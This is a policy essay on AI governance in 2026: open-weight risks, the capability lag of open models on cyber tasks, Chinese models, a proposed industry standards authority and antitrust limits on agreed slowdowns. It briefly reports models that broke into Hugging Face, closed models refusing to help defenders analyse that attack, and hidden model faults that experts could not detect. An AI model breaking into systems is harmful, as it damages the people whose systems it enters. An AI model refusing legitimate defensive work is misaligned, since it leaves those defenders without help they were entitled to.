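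Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to claims that the company wanted to ban its competitors. He wrote in a post quoted by Quartz (2026) that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that protectionist bans "would not address my most serious national security concerns". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

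Amodei has long worried that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anthropic prefers to keep the weights private and give selected organisations early access to its most capable cybersecurity models through its Project Glasswing programme (The Next Web).

A test that applies equally to open and closed models could still be harder for open ones to pass. The developer of a closed model can point to its monitoring and its power to ban users, but the developer of an open model has to show that the model is safe enough without these safeguards. Because this is a difference in risk, treating the two differently isn't necessarily unfair. But the required level of safety then matters more than the principle of testing everyone, and Amodei and an open-model developer could support the same test but disagree about which models should pass.

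### What the Hugging Face case adds

Supporters of the letter could point to the July break-in at Hugging Face as a practical example. Closed models refused to analyse the attack and an open model analysed it instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

The refusals illustrate the difficulty Kapoor and colleagues described two years earlier. Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands, so a request to explain them can resemble a request for help with an attack. A provider that tightens its safeguards will probably block more defenders as well as criminals. During a break-in, defenders may not have time to persuade the provider that they are honest.

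The case also supports the letter's argument that closed models can cause serious harm. OpenAI had kept the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face private, and that did not prevent the break-in. But OpenAI could shut down or change the models afterwards. If it had already published the weights, other people could have kept running them.

Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found to be the most capable at hacking of the open models it had tested. Safeguards had barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open models. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse requests, which would make it useful to an attacker too. One successful investigation isn't enough to show whether defenders or attackers gain more.

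Defenders could also lose access to closed models for political reasons. In June, the American government temporarily cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. A foreign hospital or power company that had built its security around one of them would have had to find a replacement quickly. If it had downloaded a model's weights instead, nobody could have withdrawn them remotely.

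### How far behind open models are

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on short tasks. On a simulated attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. Other measurements show similar gaps between open and closed models.

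| Period | What was compared | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | Hacking ability, tested by AISI | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, tested by AISI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, tested by AISI | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | General ability, on Epoch AI's index | About 4 months on average |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed, calculated by Mozilla from METR's data | About 4.4 months |
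| September 2026 | Building complete attacks, cited in the House report | About 5 months |

The last figure, which compares Zhipu's model with Mythos Preview, comes from an unnamed American frontier developer with an interest in how people see Chinese competitors. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Open models advance at different rates. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American tests but was well behind the leading American models.

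The House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than a six-month one, and the change in what the leading models can do is more important. A delay of several months mattered much less when the best closed model could solve only simple puzzles.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But few organisations can replace old software or check thousands of systems in four months, and some don't have access to the best models.

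The lag between closed and open models is roughly how long developers of closed models can charge for abilities that nobody can download. Once an open model can do the same work, customers may pay less for the older closed product. Supporters of open models argue that because the lag is short, restrictions would give the public little extra time and leave honest users with worse tools. People who favour restrictions argue that society needs more time because each dangerous ability spreads so quickly.

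The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on how much the model costs to use as well as what it can do. On short hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, while the estimated cost with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro was $0.28. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. A developer that compares only the most difficult task each model can complete would miss this difference.

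### Washington and Chinese models

The American government has so far not banned open weights. An executive order in June called for a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, but it did not authorise compulsory licensing. By September, Mozilla wrote, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". That month Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

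The November report by the two House committees takes a harder line on Chinese models. The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had been investigating since April how American companies used them. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using the models for work such as customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The committees found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model could compete at that price.

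The chairmen compare the trend to American networks' use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen argue that models could be harder to remove because people can rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. They accuse Chinese developers of using American models' answers to train their own models.

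It is reasonable to worry that a model has hidden behaviour, since experts have failed to find deliberately hidden faults even with full access to a model. This concern applies to models from any country, but a company may have more reason to worry if a hostile government can put pressure on the developer. The comparison between Chinese models and Huawei is weaker when it comes to dependence, because China could withhold future models or change their licences, but it couldn't switch off a copy running on an American company's computers.

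The report recommends building American alternatives, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats and punishing unauthorised copying of American models' abilities. It also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures could protect organisations that stop using Chinese models, but a criminal can still download the same weights. Amodei made much the same point about protectionist bans. A government worried about misuse needs to improve defences and influence what developers release, as well as what its own companies buy.

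### Between open and closed

Developers can also choose something between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. The main options differ in how much control the developer keeps and for how long. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers who want to publish weights to invest in safeguards that still work after release. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, with some weights eventually available only to verified users for approved purposes.

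In a staged release, the developer gives a small group access first and widens it as evidence comes in. Thinking Machines suggests starting with people who defend computer systems, then allowing monitored public use, and publishing the weights only if the results support it. Z.ai similarly had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Staging works best if early use is likely to reveal problems and the developer is prepared to stop. Without written conditions for stopping, it may only postpone a decision the developer has already made. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet defined what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

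The developer can also let customers retrain a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it benefits when people see this as a good compromise. The arrangement suits businesses that need a customised model and don't mind sharing their data with the host. It is less suitable for a hospital with strict privacy rules, or for defenders who need a model that no supplier can switch off.

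Giving the weights only to vetted researchers preserves much of their value for safety research. Researchers could study a model's internals and measure what it can do without its safeguards before criminals can. This option makes most sense when a model may be dangerous and outsiders need white-box access to find out. But the public still has to trust whoever chooses the researchers, and a single leak amounts to an open release. Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and copies soon spread beyond the approved users. Letting researchers work on the developer's own machines reduces the risk of a leak but gives the developer more control over what the researchers can do.

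A developer can also delay publishing the weights for a fixed time. A delay is most useful when people can use the time to reduce the danger. Software companies can fix flaws that a new model finds, so publishing its weights six months later may do much less harm. Waiting helps less with biological weapons, because society can't develop and distribute a vaccine for every possible disease in six months.

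The benefit of a delay also depends on competitors. If open models are about four months behind, a developer with the best closed model could give defenders several more months by waiting. After a year, other companies would probably have released an equally capable open model, so further delay would protect few people. A developer whose model is already well behind the best open ones has little reason to wait, provided it has tested a version without safeguards and the model stays below an absolute limit on dangerous abilities.

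## Keeping safety rules from entrenching the largest firms

A developer that delays a release for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rules or industry agreements that apply to every developer can reduce this risk. But the largest companies can usually meet a rule more easily than smaller ones, and if they also help to write it, they may use it to keep newcomers out. Critics call this regulatory capture, and in 2026 consumer groups, competing developers and officials who enforce competition law made that accusation.

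### What an audit costs a small firm

Much of an audit's cost is fixed, because the auditor has to learn how the company works and test its models whatever the company's revenue. The table shows the share of revenue a $2 million audit would take from four hypothetical companies, and how that share would change if five governments each required a separate audit.

| Yearly revenue | One $2 million audit | Five separate audits |
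|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 100% |
| $50 million | 4% | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 2% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Comparing an audit's cost with revenue can overstate the burden on an AI startup, since many startups are funded by investors. A company with $10 million in sales and $1 billion in the bank could easily afford the audit. A small firm without rich investors could not, but governments could help it a great deal by accepting each other's audits.

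A revenue threshold of $500 million, like the one in Illinois, exempts all the firms least able to bear the cost. It also gives growing companies little reason to stay below it, because crossing it would cost them only 0.4% of revenue. With a threshold of $10 million, some might limit their sales or sell themselves to a larger company. But a high revenue threshold like Illinois's can miss a well-funded startup with few customers, and a computing threshold can miss an efficiently trained model.

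Legislators could instead vary the duties by company size. They could require any developer with a sufficiently capable model to report serious incidents and let a government institute test the model at public expense, but require only large companies to pay for a full audit. The pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would also help, because each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $20 billion would pay $10 million, and a startup that spent $100 million would pay $50,000, though the startup's staff would still have to find time for the auditors.

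### When incumbents write the standard

A standard can exclude competitors even if it costs little to meet. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code that most American states adopt, voted on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Before the vote, makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, but a jury found that they had abused the process, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from competition law.

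The steel companies' argument about fumes was plausible, so it could not by itself show whether they wanted to protect the public or their sales. The way they won the vote was better evidence of their motives. AI standards present the same difficulty. For example, a requirement to monitor every user in real time might be sensible for a very dangerous model, but it would exclude all open-weight models, including harmless ones.

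### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Dario Amodei publicly called on 12 September for coordination. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

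Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed new rules, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

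The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners hadn't decided who could join or whether it should also run tests, which could duplicate the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nobody has explained how it would enforce its rules.

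It would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. The planners expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers at first, then include them if their models became capable enough. This would spare smaller developers the early costs, but the founders would set the conditions under which the rules applied to their competitors.

The planners' list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. If Barnes became an adviser, readers would have another reason to question METR's independence, because its founder would be advising a body created by three of the companies METR reviews.

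The three companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA also reserves board seats for small firms, and its board must have more public members than industry members. The AI companies' plan has no equivalent of the SEC, and they haven't said whether small developers would get seats.

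Meta is not among the founders. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' policies and found that Meta rejects reviews before release. Meta would rather give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. It argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead. Meta would also benefit commercially from avoiding such delays.

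As of the September reports, the founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Google has since proposed a different design, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which Pielemeier and colleagues describe as funded by industry and supervised by the government. It would be much closer to FINRA.

### The "cartel" argument and the replies

Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, is the authority's most outspoken critic among smaller developers. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology should progress. He calls this arrangement "a cartel by any other name" and offers two precedents.

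In 1975 the SEC gave special status to three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria that others could meet. Gomez points out that there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give risky mortgage securities their highest ratings before the 2008 crisis. The SEC admitted a few more agencies during those 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. Another cause of the bad ratings was that the companies issuing the securities chose and paid the agencies. This history supports two criticisms of the AI companies' plan, that secret criteria can protect incumbents and that certified auditors can still be too lenient if their clients pay them.

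Gomez's other precedent is a 1985 European exemption from competition law for carmakers. They had argued that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and repair them. Europe later narrowed the exemption to help independent garages compete. The case is a good warning that a company can use a real safety concern to control a neighbouring market, such as the market for AI audits.

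Cohere has its own interests. It competes with the founders, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve SaferAI assessed, so a strict common standard might require more work from it than from them. Its co-founder Nick Frosst also defends open models as protection against "tech oligarchy control", in a post quoted by BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

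Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, partly agrees. Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports that he accused the large companies of seeking protection from open-source competitors but also thought the present moment called "for coordinated safety efforts".

The three companies reply that they want government rules too. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed a federal agency that could block a dangerous model's release, with assessors assigned to companies at random. OpenAI wants to build up CAISI as the government's central testing body, though it doesn't say whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. A company interested only in excluding competitors would have little reason to ask for an agency that could block its own models, unless it expected its competitors to find the tests harder.

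Some people who worry about severe AI risks think it's worth giving up some competition to reduce them. In July, senior employees at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wanted the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The lead sponsors of the state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have also asked developers to agree on a pace that outsiders can verify.

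The argument for a slowdown depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a three-month delay deprived customers of $10 billion in benefits, and an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. But nobody can measure such a small change, so the same calculation could justify almost any restriction that sounds cautious. The companies would also need independent verification that everyone had slowed down, or the most honest one would fall behind.

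### The unpublished White House framework

A different problem is that only some companies have been able to read the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. The framework governs the voluntary reviews under June's executive order, which replaced an earlier plan for compulsory 90-day reviews. Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the government was negotiating release standards with AI companies by early July.

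The administration finished the framework by 1 August and previewed it that month with selected technology companies. It generally left smaller and open-source developers out of those conversations, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Developers that have read the framework know what the reviewers will look for and how long they will take, so they can prepare the right tests and plan their launches. Those that haven't may prepare the wrong tests, or may not know whether their models are powerful enough to need a review.

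On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump in a letter to publish the White House AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left, and consumer groups such as the National Consumers League. Their agreement is significant because they disagree about much of technology policy.

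The letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. It also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that the process could let officials restrict public access to a model. The letter describes a foreseeable harm but gives no example of a small developer that has lost business because of the secrecy. Such harm would be hard to document while the framework remains secret.

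The administration has not publicly defended the secrecy, but it could argue that hostile governments and criminals would learn from a published framework what reviewers check and what they miss. This is a good reason to withhold the test questions, but a much weaker one for keeping secret which models need a review, who conducts it, how long it takes and what happens if a model fails. The signatories accepted that the government might need to keep some parts confidential.

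Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to make the government release the framework and the legal authority behind it. A court could order this, but the Act lets the government withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets. The White House could answer the competition complaint sooner by briefing smaller developers on the same terms as large ones.

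### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn the worst kinds, such as price-fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and asking whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with a less restrictive agreement. Safety standards can often pass this test, but an agreement to slow AI development is legally much riskier.

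| What the companies agree to do | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety test that anyone can use | Usually lawful |
| Share reports of attacks and flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| Certify auditors | Usually lawful if the criteria are objective and open to all |
| Refuse to deal with uncertified developers | Doubtful, especially if they control something competitors need |
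| Hold back any model that fails a shared safety test | Uncertain; depends on how narrow and objective the test is |
| Limit the pace of development, or pause together | Most doubtful, because it directly restricts innovation |

An agreement between competitors may be illegal under antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

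Enforcers have also challenged agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit over an alleged conspiracy to delay pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be delaying a technology that might endanger the public rather than protect it. That could help them show a benefit, but their agreement would still limit technical development.

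Companies have some safer options. Each can slow down on its own, and they can jointly lobby the government to impose a slowdown on everyone. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, though the routes differ in protection and oversight. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told American enforcers that collaboration between AI companies can help competition. But it included "the suppression of innovation" among the harms that enforcers should look for, and an agreed slowdown might cause that harm.

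In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not escape antitrust liability by arguing that government employees had tacitly approved their scheme. So the White House's informal advice to agree on standards first would probably not protect the three AI companies if their agreement violated antitrust law.

Companies that want formal reassurance about antitrust law could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would have to describe their plan in detail before carrying it out, and the department would say whether it currently intended to sue. The letter would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Under a 2004 law, plaintiffs who win a case against a standards body can recover only their actual losses, not the usual triple damages, if the body has notified the government and has open procedures, a balance of interests, decisions by consensus and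 a right of appeal. This protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the body, and only Congress could give them a full exemption.

European and British law have similar prohibitions. Companies can defend an agreement if it produces benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. They can also ask for informal guidance, though enforcers don't have to give it.

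### The lawsuit over the slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" if it didn't want to mediate them itself. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis publicly supported the call to slow down. Altman later said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual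 accountability", as the complaint puts it, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed them. Four executives publicly supporting the same idea may not be enough to prove an agreement, but a detailed private plan with dates and limits would make the subscribers' case much stronger. The lawsuit may therefore discourage the companies from making the specific, verifiable commitments that a useful slowdown would need.

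Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection or whether courts could already identify genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation under existing law. If they can, a broad exemption would mainly protect agreements that courts would otherwise reject.

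### What enforcers have said and done

American companies have little official guidance on the subject. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had no draft replacement when they opened a public inquiry in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC asked for views on subjects including information sharing and new technologies. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

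Officials have been sceptical of the AI companies' request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and exemptions from competition law. He thought the regulations would protect them from new competitors. Another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety collaborations before judging them. But after the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

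The EU's competition chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This could be true if customers choose safer products or if competitors expose each other's faults. The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who were never customers.

Enforcers have otherwise concentrated on ordinary market power. The FTC (2025) published a staff report in January 2025 on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Google's use of publishers' content for AI and Meta's restrictions on rival AI services in WhatsApp. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In October 2025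 it gave Google's search business, including its AI-generated summaries, a status that lets the authority impose rules of conduct. None of these actions settles whether AI developers can agree on safety standards or a slower pace.

### Telling a safety rule from a protective one

Four questions help to show whether a rule is likely to protect the public or the companies that already lead the market.

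| Question | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it | The administration, after talks with AI companies |
| Are the criteria public? | Not yet | No |
| Can a small entrant meet it? | Unknown; its planners had not settled membership or thresholds | Unknown; most small developers have not seen it |
| Who hears appeals? | Nobody named so far | No public procedure |

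A safety rule can be good even if large developers helped write it, because they know their systems best. The Illinois audit law, for example, includes changes that Anthropic requested. But elected legislators voted on a public text, the law exempts companies with low revenue, and a developer that the state sues can defend itself in court. The Standards Authority's founders would have much more control, because they would choose the rules, the thresholds and possibly the auditors without needing approval from anyone outside the industry.

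Appeals matter most when an industry body can damage a competitor's business. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their direct wire connections to a nonmember broker. The exchange had given the broker no explanation or hearing, and the SEC had no power to review the decision. A small AI developer could be in a similar position if customers or insurers began to require the authority's approval.

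Neither case proves capture. The authority does not exist yet, and the unpublished framework may be fair and easy to follow. The White House could remove most of the suspicion by publishing the framework's scope, timetable and appeals procedure while keeping the test questions secret. To do the same, the authority's founders would have to give up more control by reserving seats for small developers, publishing the thresholds before they take effect, and letting an outside body overrule them.
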